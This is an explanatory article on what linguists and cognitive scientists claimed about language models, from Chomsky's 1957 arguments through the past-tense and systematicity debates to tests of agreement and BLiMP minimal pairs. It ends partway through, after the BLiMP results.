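# What linguists and cognitive scientists said about large language models, and how it turned out

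## Who gave verdicts on language models, and what kinds of claim they made

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict the next word from enormous quantities of text. Companies train them further to hold conversations, write software and solve problems. The best-known product is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Linguists, who study the structure of human languages, and cognitive scientists, who study the mind through psychology, linguistics, philosophy and computing, had opinions on such programs long before the public had heard of them. Noam Chomsky, the most influential linguist of the last century, argued in the 1950s that statistics over sentences could not capture grammar. Since about 2019, many scholars have argued that the new programs cannot really learn a language, mean anything by their words, or reason. Many of their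 colleagues disagree, and in 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language.

These verdicts are hard to compare because they concern different models and are not all the same kind of claim.

### How a language model is made

In the definition that Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, gives, a language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and predicts the next one. In practice the output is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model of English puts more probability on "are" than on "is". Multiplying the successive predictions gives the probability of a whole sentence:

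P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

To produce new text, the program picks a next token, adds it to what is already there and predicts again.

Claude Shannon, an American mathematician, described the first such models in 1948. They counted how often short runs of words occur. A model that counts runs of three words cannot connect "are" with "keys" in the example, because "keys" lies too far back. Today's models use neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are set by numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It does this over billions or trillions of examples, and nobody writes in any rules of grammar. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced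 the transformer, the network design now in general use. Its "attention" mechanism lets the network draw directly on any earlier word. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist at Brown University, heard one of its inventors present it. In an oral history published by Quanta Magazine, she recalled his point that the model "was not designed with any insights from language".

Scaling means enlarging the network, the training text and the computation together. The reasoning behind it is that a good enough predictor of text should do any task that can be phrased as a text to be continued. For example, a model that predicts well enough will continue "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:" with a correct Italian sentence. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues identified size, in all three respects, as the main determinant of how well a model predicts. In June of that year OpenAI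 released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as the model before it. Users found that they could teach it a new task in three or four lines of ordinary English. But it still only continued text, so it might respond to a question with more questions.

Most of what people now associate with these systems came after that. By 2022 developers were training large models to follow instructions, first on example dialogues and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. ChatGPT came out of this work. From late 2024 developers increasingly added a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums or software that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Models trained this way, which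 developers call reasoning models, write out long working before they answer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review of the year that Willison (2025) quotes, called this kind of training the "de facto new major stage" of 2025. Developers also connect models to tools such as web search, a memory, and a computer that runs the code they write, so that a system can look up a fact or carry out a calculation instead of predicting the result.

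According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from size alone. In July 2025, reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

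A verdict on a language model therefore needs a date, because the systems have changed. GPT-3, as tested in 2020, was a scaled-up network trained only to predict the next word. ChatGPT in early 2023 had also been trained to follow instructions, but it had not been trained on checkable problems and, for most users, had no tools. The claim that "these systems only learn to predict text" was accurate for GPT-3 but is incomplete for a system of 2026, which has also learned from right and wrong answers and often takes in images and sound. Whether these additions affect an argument that starts from that claim depends on the argument.

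### The camps

Generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky founded, describes a language by the rules that build its sentences, including the unlimited number that nobody has yet spoken. Most generative linguists are also nativists, who think that children acquire language with the help of inborn knowledge specific to language. Their main argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, is that children seem to hear too little to work out the grammar otherwise.

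The symbolic view concerns thought in general. It holds that the mind applies rules to structured symbols with variables, much as algebra has rules that hold for any x. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince defended it in 1988 against the neural networks of the day, and Gary Marcus, a former student of Pinker's, has defended it against later ones. People who hold this view are often nativists, but it doesn't require nativism, since a person might learn the symbols and the rules.

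Pinker and Prince were arguing against the connectionists, above all David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who modelled thought with networks of simple units that learn from examples. Around 1990, Jeffrey Elman extended the approach to sentences, and his networks are direct ancestors of today's language models. Usage-based linguists, such as the psychologist Michael Tomasello, share the connectionists' doubts about inborn grammar and think children build grammar from the phrases they hear and use. A machine that learns grammar from text would fit this view, but many of these linguists also think children learn by working out what other people intend, so they had their own reason to doubt that text would be enough.

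Doubts about neural networks extended beyond nativists. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) points out that even researchers who believed in statistical learning expected little from networks. In 2006 Nick Chater and colleagues, who were willing to explain language learning by probabilities, wrote that "connectionism is no panacea here" and that its simulations often scaled poorly. In 2011 Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues cited a "strong consensus" in cognitive science and AI that thought requires symbols and structures.

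Researchers still disagreed after language models became fluent. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* received 25 commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article, and Futrell and Mahowald (2026) quote several in their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* Johan Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics", while the psychologist Gary Lupyan writes that they "have learned to use language". The philosopher Raphaël Millière finds the article's position, that the models inform linguistic theory without replacing it, "a compelling middle path", but the linguists Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz call this centrism "an illusion". Some linguists gave mixed verdicts. Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, holds that the models do not refute Chomsky's theories, because they differ from brains in too many ways, but that their success makes his claims about innateness less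 plausible.

### Three kinds of claim

The same critic might claim that a network means nothing by the word "bear", that it does not learn as a child does, and that no network will answer a particular question correctly. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

"A network means nothing by the word 'bear'" is an in-principle claim. It denies a property to a whole kind of system, whatever its size and however well it performs. Fluent talk about bears does not refute it, because the critic already grants the fluency. Critics support such a claim by arguing from the nature of the system to the absence of the property. A false premise, a gap in the reasoning, or an example of a system of that kind that has the property would defeat it. Bolhuis and colleagues make an in-principle claim about grammar when they contrast the "probabilistic nature" of language models with the human mind, which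 builds phrases inside phrases by a recursive procedure. Futrell and Mahowald answer with the probabilistic context-free grammar, a long-established device whose rules build phrases inside phrases and each carry a probability. This example shows that a probabilistic system can have hierarchical structure. Finding out whether any actual language model has that structure requires looking inside the models or testing them.

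People also disagree about what "means" and "understands" require. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. They deliberately left "understand" undefined. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computation, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 67% agreed for models that also have images or other such data. Yet only 36% agreed that text-only tests could measure understanding even in principle. Some respondents must therefore have thought that a machine could learn to understand from text but that no written test could show that it had. The sample was about 5% of the field and leaned towards Americans and Twitter users, so the exact percentages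 deserve little weight. The split is probably real, though, and if it is, no test score could have settled the question for everyone.

"A network does not learn as a child does" is an explanatory claim, because it concerns whether we can learn anything about people from the machine. Even a brilliant performance is weak evidence on that question. Dozens of different procedures can sort a list of numbers, and nobody can tell from the sorted list alone which one produced it. Philip Resnik, and separately Nair and Phillips, similarly argue in their commentaries that a model can match what people do with sentences without using the same steps, let alone the same machinery. The useful evidence comes from comparing networks with people. Researchers can give a network roughly as much language as a child hears and see whether it learns things in a similar order, makes similar mistakes and extends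 what it has learned to new sentences in a similar way. Futrell and Mahowald reply to the sorting example that sorting is easy, and easy problems have many solutions. Using language has to satisfy many demands at once, so perhaps only a few solutions exist, and brains and networks may have arrived at similar ones. Much of the dispute about explanation depends on whether that is true.

A network can also be evidence about an explanatory claim without resembling a child. If the argument for inborn grammar is that nobody could learn a certain pattern from the available sentences without it, then a network that learns the pattern from those sentences weakens the argument, regardless of how the network works inside. Hao adds, however, that neural networks are not blank slates either. Their design makes some patterns easier to learn than others, so no learner, human or artificial, learns purely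 from data.

"No network will answer this question correctly" is a capability prediction, so it is tested by performance. One later network that answers correctly refutes it, provided that the question was not among its training texts and that it answers consistently, even when the question is reworded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists contaminated tests among the reasons why benchmark scores can mislead, and notes that irrelevant information in a maths problem can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Support for a capability prediction builds up slowly, as larger and better-trained systems keep failing. Christopher Potts, who chairs the linguistics department at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine about a small prediction of his own. When his group got early access to GPT-3, he planned to expose it as a "party trick" by giving it logic questions he was sure it would fail. After several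 tries, he had to admit to the group that it was more than that.

"GPT-3 gets this wrong" is an observation, and it stays true of GPT-3 whatever later models do. The mistake is to treat such an observation, without saying so, as a forecast or a claim about what is possible. Futrell and Mahowald call this the "As Good As It Gets Assumption". They apply the term to objections that the research focuses too much on English, or that the models are too big and too little is disclosed about them, which are current problems that could be fixed.

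A single sentence often contains more than one kind of claim. In their commentary, Elliot Murphy and colleagues write that language models "do not infer grammar the way humans do", which is an explanatory claim, and in the same sentence that they "fail to capture fundamental principles of linguistic structure", which is a claim about what the models can do. Their evidence includes a prompt in which the invented word "glart" is both the name of a group of aliens and a verb meaning "to please", and the model has to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure of the answer themselves. They tried the prompt on newer models, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had intended. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that a single prompt is thin evidence, but if newer models do pass such tests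 reliably, that would remove one reason for the second claim and leave the first largely unaffected.

### Whose expertise covers what

Linguists are well qualified to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, what rule it illustrates, and whether a test of grammar really tests grammar. Developmental psychologists know how children learn, and philosophers and semanticists have thought hardest about what it takes to mean something. In-principle and explanatory claims therefore fall largely within these people's expertise, although such claims also require a correct description of the machine, which comes from computer science. Predictions about what networks will do in three years depend on how much money and computation companies use, what data they find, and what training methods someone invents. Expertise in syntax gives no special insight into any of these, and a construction that is hard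 for linguistic theory to describe is not necessarily hard for a network to learn.

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) defines epistemic trespassers as experts in one field who pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or skills to judge well. His stock example is Linus Pauling, the double Nobel laureate who promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment. The charge fits a linguist's forecast about engineering better than it fits her claim about meaning. But many questions about language models are what Ballantyne calls hybridized, meaning that they need evidence or skills from more than one field, so almost everyone who answers them is trespassing a little. Engineers do it too, and Futrell and Mahowald report that engineers widely believe decades of linguistic theory were a mistake.

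Working in the field did not help much with forecasts either. In the 2022 survey, half of the respondents expected that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems in their own field. Only 17% thought that scaled-up versions of existing methods would be enough to solve all of them, although on average respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would think so. The sceptical majority may still prove technically right about scaling, since developers have also added new kinds of training. But ChatGPT came out six months after the survey, and Iz Beltagy, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems his colleagues had been working on disappeared in a day.

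## Why grammar was thought beyond statistics and neural networks, 1957 to 2001

Many scholars who expected little from language models had reasons that were decades old. Between 1957 and 2001, linguists, philosophers and psychologists published several arguments about what statistics and neural networks could not do, and each led readers to expect a particular failure from a machine that learns from examples. The arguments were mostly about people, and the original writers did not always draw conclusions about machines from them.

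### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, set linguists the task of writing, for each language, a grammar that generates all its grammatical sentences and no others. He then asked what makes a string of words grammatical. It can't be that somebody has already said it, since speakers constantly produce new sentences. Nor can it be that the string makes sense, because "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense and English speakers still recognise it as a sentence, while they reject "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He used the same pair against statistics:

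1. Neither string, nor any part of either, has presumably ever occurred in English conversation or writing.
2. Any statistical model will therefore rule out both on the same grounds, as equally remote from English.
3. English speakers treat the two differently. They read the first with normal sentence intonation and the second like a list of unrelated words, and they find the first much easier to remember.
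4. So knowing what is grammatical is not a matter of knowing what is probable.

Chomsky concluded that probabilistic models give "no particular insight" into some of the basic problems of syntax. In a footnote, he said he would not argue that a subtler link between statistics and grammar was unthinkable, but that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws.

The argument's weak point is the step from "never seen" to "equally improbable". Fernando Pereira, a researcher at AT&T, pointed out that this step holds only for a model that sets an event's probability equal to its frequency in the data, so that anything unseen gets zero. Statisticians already knew that this was a bad method, because it fits chance features of the sample. Pereira (2000) noted in *Formal grammar and information theory* that a technique for reserving some probability for unseen events, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good,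 had appeared in print in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

Pereira then ran the test. His model predicted each word from the word just before it, but by way of 16 hidden classes:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) × p(c | x), summed over the classes c

Here x is the previous word and y the next one. A standard algorithm learned the classes from newspaper text by adjusting the probabilities until they fitted the observed pairs of words. If "green" tends to lead to the same class as other adjectives do, and "ideas" is a fairly likely word from that class, the model will give "green ideas" a reasonable probability even if the pair never appeared in the text. The model is also much smaller than a table of all possible pairs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table has 100 million entries, while the class model needs about 320,000. Pereira multiplied the probabilities of successive words in Chomsky's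 sentence and in its reversal, and found the original about 200,000 times as probable.

Sprouse et al., who are linguists, also concede that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings. Using counts of three-word sequences, they estimate that the reversed string is about 38 times less probable than the original.

This refutes the claim of equal remoteness, but it does not make grammaticality the same thing as probability. A long, correct sentence full of rare words can easily be less probable than a short, garbled one, so later tests of grammar compare sentences that differ in a single respect.

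Chomsky also had a better argument against models like Pereira's. He noted that however many words a model looks at together, some strings are wrong as a whole even though every stretch of that length is good English. In "The man who knows the people you met in Paris last summer are here", the error shows up only if you connect "man" with "are". In *Three Models for the Description of Language*, Chomsky argued that no machine that steps through a fixed number of states can serve as a grammar of English, and that models get no closer to one by counting longer runs of words. Pereira's model is a machine of this kind, and it would miss the error. But the result covers only that class of machine. A transformer can draw on any earlier word in its context window, so whether it connects "man" with "are" has to be tested by experiment.

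Hao reads the original claim more charitably. In 1969 Chomsky explained that he had been arguing against a narrow theory of learning, in which a speaker's language could contain only sentences the speaker had already met. On that reading, he meant that probabilities are no use without an account of how the learner generalises. Nobody who builds language models would disagree, since every such model generalises somehow. But many readers took the book to mean that a machine trained on strings of words would pick up common phrases and never learn grammar.

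### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's followers also argued from what children hear. Hao reproduces a version of the argument that Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, two of its critics, set out in 2002:

1. Children learn their first language either from data alone or with the help of inborn preparation.
2. A child who learned from data alone could never learn anything for which the crucial evidence was missing.
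3. Children do learn such things.
4. So they learn with the help of inborn preparation.

The usual example is the English yes/no question. To turn "The subjects will be paid" into a question, you move "will" to the front. A child who hears many such pairs could conclude either that the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "will" or "is") moves, or that the main clause's auxiliary does. Both rules give "Will the subjects be paid?"

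The two rules produce different questions from "The subjects who will act as controls will be paid". Moving the first auxiliary produces "Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?", which is ungrammatical. Moving the main clause's auxiliary produces the correct question, "Will the subjects who will act as controls be paid?" The wrong rule looks simpler because it depends only on word order, while the right one depends on how the sentence divides into clauses. Nativists held that children settle on the right rule even though they hear few or no questions that would show which rule is right. Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama added in 1987 that hearing correct sentences may lead a child to add rules but won't necessarily lead her to drop a wrong one.

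Pereira, citing work by Pullum, replied that the supposedly absent sentences do occur with significant frequency. He also questioned what their absence would establish. Every learner must restrict the hypotheses it considers in order to generalise from limited data, but that restriction need not be specific to language. Mathematicians can measure how hard a set of hypotheses is to learn, whatever the hypotheses are about, by counting, roughly speaking, the different ways its members can sort a sample. Chomsky had proposed in the 1980s that children choose among a finite set of possible grammars. Pereira answered that some infinite sets are learnable on this measure, and that searching even a finite set can take impossibly long, so finiteness is neither necessary nor enough for learning.

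Researchers have used neural networks to test which rule a learner picks up for forming questions. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 experiment in which McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, to turn statements into questions. The networks learned a rule based on word order, as a nativist would have predicted. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their networks learned the rule based on structure. The nativists were therefore right that the data alone do not determine the rule and that the learner's own biases matter, but in this case changing the objective was enough to supply the right bias. Hao cautions that an easier test, which checks only whether a network gives the correct question a higher probability, does not show much. Such a network does not form questions by moving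 words, so there is no particular reason to expect it to double the "will".

### Systematicity

With the connectionists' networks of the 1980s, the argument moved from grammar to thought in general. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the mind could not be such a network. They observed that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book, by contrast, might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They argued that thought is like real speech in this respect, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They were even prepared to bet that no animal could learn to pick the picture with the square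 larger than the triangle and be unable to learn the reverse.

They explained this by structure. If a sentence consists of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, anyone who can build one such sentence can also build it with the nouns swapped. They argued that thoughts must therefore have parts too, and that the thought that John loves the girl must have the same parts as the thought that the girl loves John. In the networks they had in mind, a unit or group of units stands for something as a whole. A researcher may label a unit "John loves the girl", but no part of the unit corresponds to John or the girl, so nothing prevents a network from having one thought without the other. A network could infer "John went to the store" from a sentence saying that John and Mary went, or that John and three others went, but fail when the sentence is about John and two others. Gaps like these should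 be normal in a network, but people don't have them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the reply that networks could be built without gaps. They answered that this would describe the fact without explaining it, because one would still need a mechanism that keeps the gaps out, and the only one anybody knew of was a system that manipulates structured symbols. A network might be wired up to be such a system, but it would then relate to the mind roughly as circuits relate to a computer program, and the symbolic theory of thought would be unchanged. McLaughlin (2009) states the dilemma in *Systematicity redux*: a network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a symbolic system is not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

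Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, suggested in response that networks could represent the parts of a thought, but that each part would vary with its context. The "coffee" in "can with coffee" would differ somewhat from the one in "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time, and they saw no way for merely similar meanings to make it valid.

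The dilemma is a claim about explanation, so a network's success can't easily refute it. A symbolic theorist can always reply that the network must be implementing symbols, and deciding whether it is means looking inside. The expectation of arbitrary gaps, by contrast, is about performance, and researchers have tested it on modern networks since 2018. It rested on the premise that nobody knew another mechanism, which was fair in 1988 but could stop being true as soon as someone found one, perhaps by training a network rather than designing it.

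### The past tense of English verbs

The dispute over verbs was narrower and produced more evidence. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland published a network with two layers of units, one for the sounds of a verb's stem and one for the sounds of its past tense. They trained it on pairs such as "walk" and "walked" or "sing" and "sang". The network contained no rule for adding "-ed" and no list of exceptions, yet it formed many regular and irregular past tenses correctly. Given a new verb, it produced the ending that best fit the similar-sounding verbs in its training.

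Three long critiques followed in a single issue of the journal *Cognition*. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) call Pinker and Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* the most influential of them. Pinker and Prince argued that the network was the wrong tool for regular verbs. Irregular verbs come in families that sound alike, such as "sing", "ring" and "drink", so a device that detects correlations between sounds suits them well. The regular rule applies by default to any verb, whatever its sound. English speakers say that a hockey player "high-sticked" the goalie, not "high-stuck", because the verb comes from the noun "stick". A network that has access only to sounds can't tell this verb from the ordinary "stick". Pinker and Prince added that children hear almost no verbs of this kind, and saw this as another case of the poverty of the stimulus.

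The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked Pinker and Prince whether they meant that no network could learn the past tense. They replied in *Harnad .vs. Pinker & Prince on language acquisition/connectionism* (1988), which appeared on the mailing list AIList Digest that September, that they had never claimed this. Some networks might well learn the past tense, they said, and a network wired to behave exactly like a rule certainly could. Their question was how children do it. They did predict that any similar network working from sounds would fail in similar ways, but they expressly limited the prediction to that type, not all networks "in general, in principle, forever". The prediction had already passed one test. Dana Egedi and Richard Sproat had built a network with three layers instead of two, a better learning procedure and a different way of coding sounds, and it succeeded and failed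 on nearly the same things as the original network.

Harnad was unimpressed by two failures. He argued that adding "-ed" works for most verbs, so a good enough statistical learner should discover it as the default. Pinker and Prince replied that demonstrating this would be a significant advance.

Connectionists spent years trying to supply one. Plunkett, in *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition*, trained three-layer networks on vocabularies that varied in the number of verbs of each type and how often each occurred, and compared hit rates and types of error. In 2002 McClelland and Patterson defended a single network for regular and irregular verbs against what they saw as one tradition running from Chomsky through Fodor and Pylyshyn to Pinker. They argued in part that irregular verbs are not so irregular. "Kept" and "said" still end in the sounds "t" and "d", as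 regular past tenses do, and they argued that a strict division between a rule and a memorised list doesn't explain this.

Elman (1990) trained a network to predict the next word in short artificial sentences with a small vocabulary. The network read one word at a time and kept a trace of its previous internal state. It came to represent nouns differently from verbs, and living things differently from objects, without being given those categories. Because the language was so simple, the result showed only that prediction can yield some grammatical categories, but it was direct evidence against the idea that a learner of word sequences can learn only surface patterns.

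Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the past-tense question in 2018 with a recurrent network of the kind then used for translation. It overcame most of the failings that Pinker and Prince had listed, including poor performance on regular verbs it had not seen. Kirov and Cotterell also reported that it treated invented verbs much as people do. In 2019, Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater tested that result by training the same network repeatedly from different random starting points. Its agreement with human judgements varied a good deal from run to run, and even when they pooled the runs, it matched people less well than an older model built on rules. Harnad was right, then, that a network could learn the default, but Pinker and Prince had said they were asking how people do it, and that question remained open.

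### Output equals input

Marcus put the symbolic case in its most general form in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). His central example, which he first published in 1998, involves no language at all, and Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, uses it again. A network receives a binary number and has to return the same number. Its training examples are all even, which means that they end in 0:

| Input | Correct output | Network's output after training |
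|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network copies new even numbers correctly but gets odd ones wrong, because training adjusts each output unit's connections separately. The unit for the last digit has only ever had to produce 0, so it learns to produce 0 every time, and what the other units have learned about copying doesn't carry over to it. Adding layers or units made no difference in Marcus's experiments. People looking at the same examples see at once that the output equals the input, whatever the input is. Marcus takes this ability to generalise to any input as the mark of a rule with a variable in it. He and his colleagues also reported in 1999 that seven-month-old infants who had heard syllables in a pattern such as "la ta ta" recognised the pattern in new syllables.

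"The last digit is always 0" fits every training example as well as "copy the input" does. The network fails because it generalises differently from people, so this case has the same form as the one about questions. The failure also depends on the network's design. Marcus himself says that the outcome varies with how the problem is represented, and his claim concerned certain kinds of network. A network that applies the same connections at every position, as transformers do, at least has a way to carry over what it learned about one digit to another.

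Marcus distinguished networks that implement symbols from networks meant to do without them, and he recommended hybrids. He and Pinker had already proposed one for the past tense, with a rule for regular verbs and a network-like memory for irregular ones.

### From theories of the mind to expectations about machines

None of these arguments establishes that the human way of mastering language is the only way. But together they encouraged an inference that needs that premise, namely that networks won't master language because they lack the inborn grammar or symbols through which people master it.

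The poverty of the stimulus argument shows the gap most clearly. It starts from how little language children hear, whereas a language model may train on thousands of times as much. Children may rarely hear questions such as "Will the subjects who will act as controls be paid?", but trillions of words of text contain many of them. A nativist could therefore accept every success of such a model and still hold that children need innate knowledge of grammar.

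The arguments from systematicity and variables need an unstated premise, that no undiscovered mechanism would work. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that symbolic systems were the only known mechanism for systematicity, and Marcus in 2020 still called operations over variables "the only known solution" to generalising beyond the training examples. The failure to find another mechanism is a reason to doubt that one exists, and the networks of the time did fail. But it is weaker than a proof, and it gets weaker as more people search with more money. Marcus nevertheless used it to forecast that systems that do not reason over structured internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2", OpenAI's language model of 2019.

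The claim that networks have no symbols or grammar may be true of a network before training but false afterwards. Futrell and Mahowald use the name "String Statistics Strawman" for the mistaken argument that language models cannot have grammar because they learn from strings of words, and Chomsky showed in 1957 that statistics over strings are not enough. They reply that, by the same reasoning, people who learn language from sound could represent only sounds.

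Pinker and Prince had been more careful about what a network's failure showed than many who cited them, but they also had an objection to networks that succeeded. They wrote that a model able to learn every possible correlation among a set of features would not be a model of a human being. Harnad thought this sounded like a Catch-22, since a weak network would fail to learn the past tense and a strong one would learn too much to resemble a child. It is a Catch-22 if the objection is to what networks can do, but it is reasonable as a point about explanation. Critics raised it again decades later, when they complained that language models can also learn languages no human could.

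## How much grammar neural networks learned, 2016 to 2026

Critics restated the case against statistical learning of grammar shortly before researchers could test it properly. In 2011, as Futrell and Mahowald recount, Robert Berwick and colleagues doubted that recurrent networks could ever do much better than a model of adjacent word pairs. In 2015 Martin Everaert and colleagues, Chomsky among them, claimed that no statistical method could tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless it had the right formal structures built in. The networks of the time gave them little reason to think otherwise. In 2011, one of the best produced sentences about "consistent street forests" in "the 15th century BE". From 2016, researchers trained networks on ordinary text and tested them on one rule of grammar at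 a time.

### Agreement across intervening nouns

After "The keys to the cabinet", a learner that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would choose "is". Psychologists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor, because people sometimes make this mistake too.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million sentences with present-tense verbs from Wikipedia. In their first experiment, an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over many words, read each sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was given the right answer for every training sentence. It was wrong on only 0.83% of new sentences, but a version given only the common nouns was wrong on only 4.2%, because most sentences are easy. The full network made more errors when the sentence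 contained attractors, nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. Its error rate rose to about 6% when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and to 17.6% with four attractors. The nouns-only versions did worse than guessing on sentences with attractors.

Linzen and colleagues then trained an LSTM as a language model, which had to predict the next word without any hints about grammar. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave "write" a higher probability than "writes" where the sentence needed "write". The model was wrong 6.78% of the time overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A much larger language model from Google, with about a billion weights and a billion words of training text, still failed on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was an "insufficient"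 training signal for this kind of rule. They also thought the result made such a network less plausible as a model of a child, since children rarely hear ungrammatical sentences labelled as such.

Sixteen months later Linzen co-authored a paper that came close to reversing this conclusion. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs only to predict the next word, on about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages. A network might choose "bark" in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To remove this shortcut, they replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb in real sentences with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Like Chomsky's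 "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the new sentences were grammatical but meaningless.

In Italian, the LSTM chose the right form in 92.1% of the real sentences and 85.5% of the nonsense ones. Italian speakers recruited online scored 94.5% and 88.4%. A model that counted runs of up to five words scored 52.8% on the nonsense sentences, about chance, so Berwick's comparison with word pairs did not hold up. The LSTM did worse in English, at 81.0% and 74.1%, although the English test had only 41 original sentences. It is unlikely to have relied on memorised phrases, because the constructions were rare even in the language that used them most.

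Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English network on the 2016 test sentences. It did far better than the Google model, which had trained on more than ten times as much text, and came close to the network that had trained on agreement directly. They attributed this to careful tuning but could not say which differences mattered. The 2016 error rates were accurate for the networks tested, but the conclusions drawn from them underestimated what word prediction could teach the same kind of network.

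According to Futrell and Mahowald, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability in every test sentence with a plural subject but in only 79% of those with a singular one, while people get such verbs right about 85% of the time. The linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir argue that these errors are of different kinds, because people have perfect underlying knowledge of the rule and sometimes slip in applying it, whereas a network has no knowledge separate from its performance. Futrell and Mahowald answer that linguists never observe anyone's underlying knowledge directly but infer it from how people perform, and can do the same for a network. That seems right, though the inference is safer when there is a good theory of why the slips happen, as there is for people.

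### Minimal pairs

To test rules other than agreement, researchers needed a method that cancels out the effect of rare words, which can make a grammatical sentence less probable than an ungrammatical one. GPT-2, for example, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired". Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, in which two sentences match in length and vocabulary except at the point where one breaks a rule.

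Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, produced 67,000 such pairs for English. Linguists wrote templates for 67 contrasts in 12 areas of grammar, and a program filled each template with words from a list of over 3,000 to make 1,000 pairs. One pair is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". To score a pair, the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two whole sentences. The model gets the pair right if

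P(grammatical sentence) > P(ungrammatical sentence)

and its score is the percentage of pairs it gets right, so guessing earns 50%. The model never has to answer a question, and the test needs no further training, which could have taught it the grammar it was supposed to reveal.

| Model | Training text | All pairs | Subject-verb agreement | Islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of five-word runs | 3.1 billion words | 61.2% | 60.3% | 57.2% |
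| LSTM | 83 million | 69.8% | 80.1% | 46.6% |
| Transformer-XL | 103 million | 69.6% | 76.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion | 81.5% | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| Individual people | | 88.6% | 90.9% | 84.9% |

Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. English allows "Which bikes is John fixing?" but not "Which is John fixing bikes?", where "which" has moved to the front without "bikes". These rules are a favourite example of knowledge that children could hardly pick up from what they hear, and the two smaller networks did no better than chance on them. The counting model did worse overall than both networks, despite having far more text than either.

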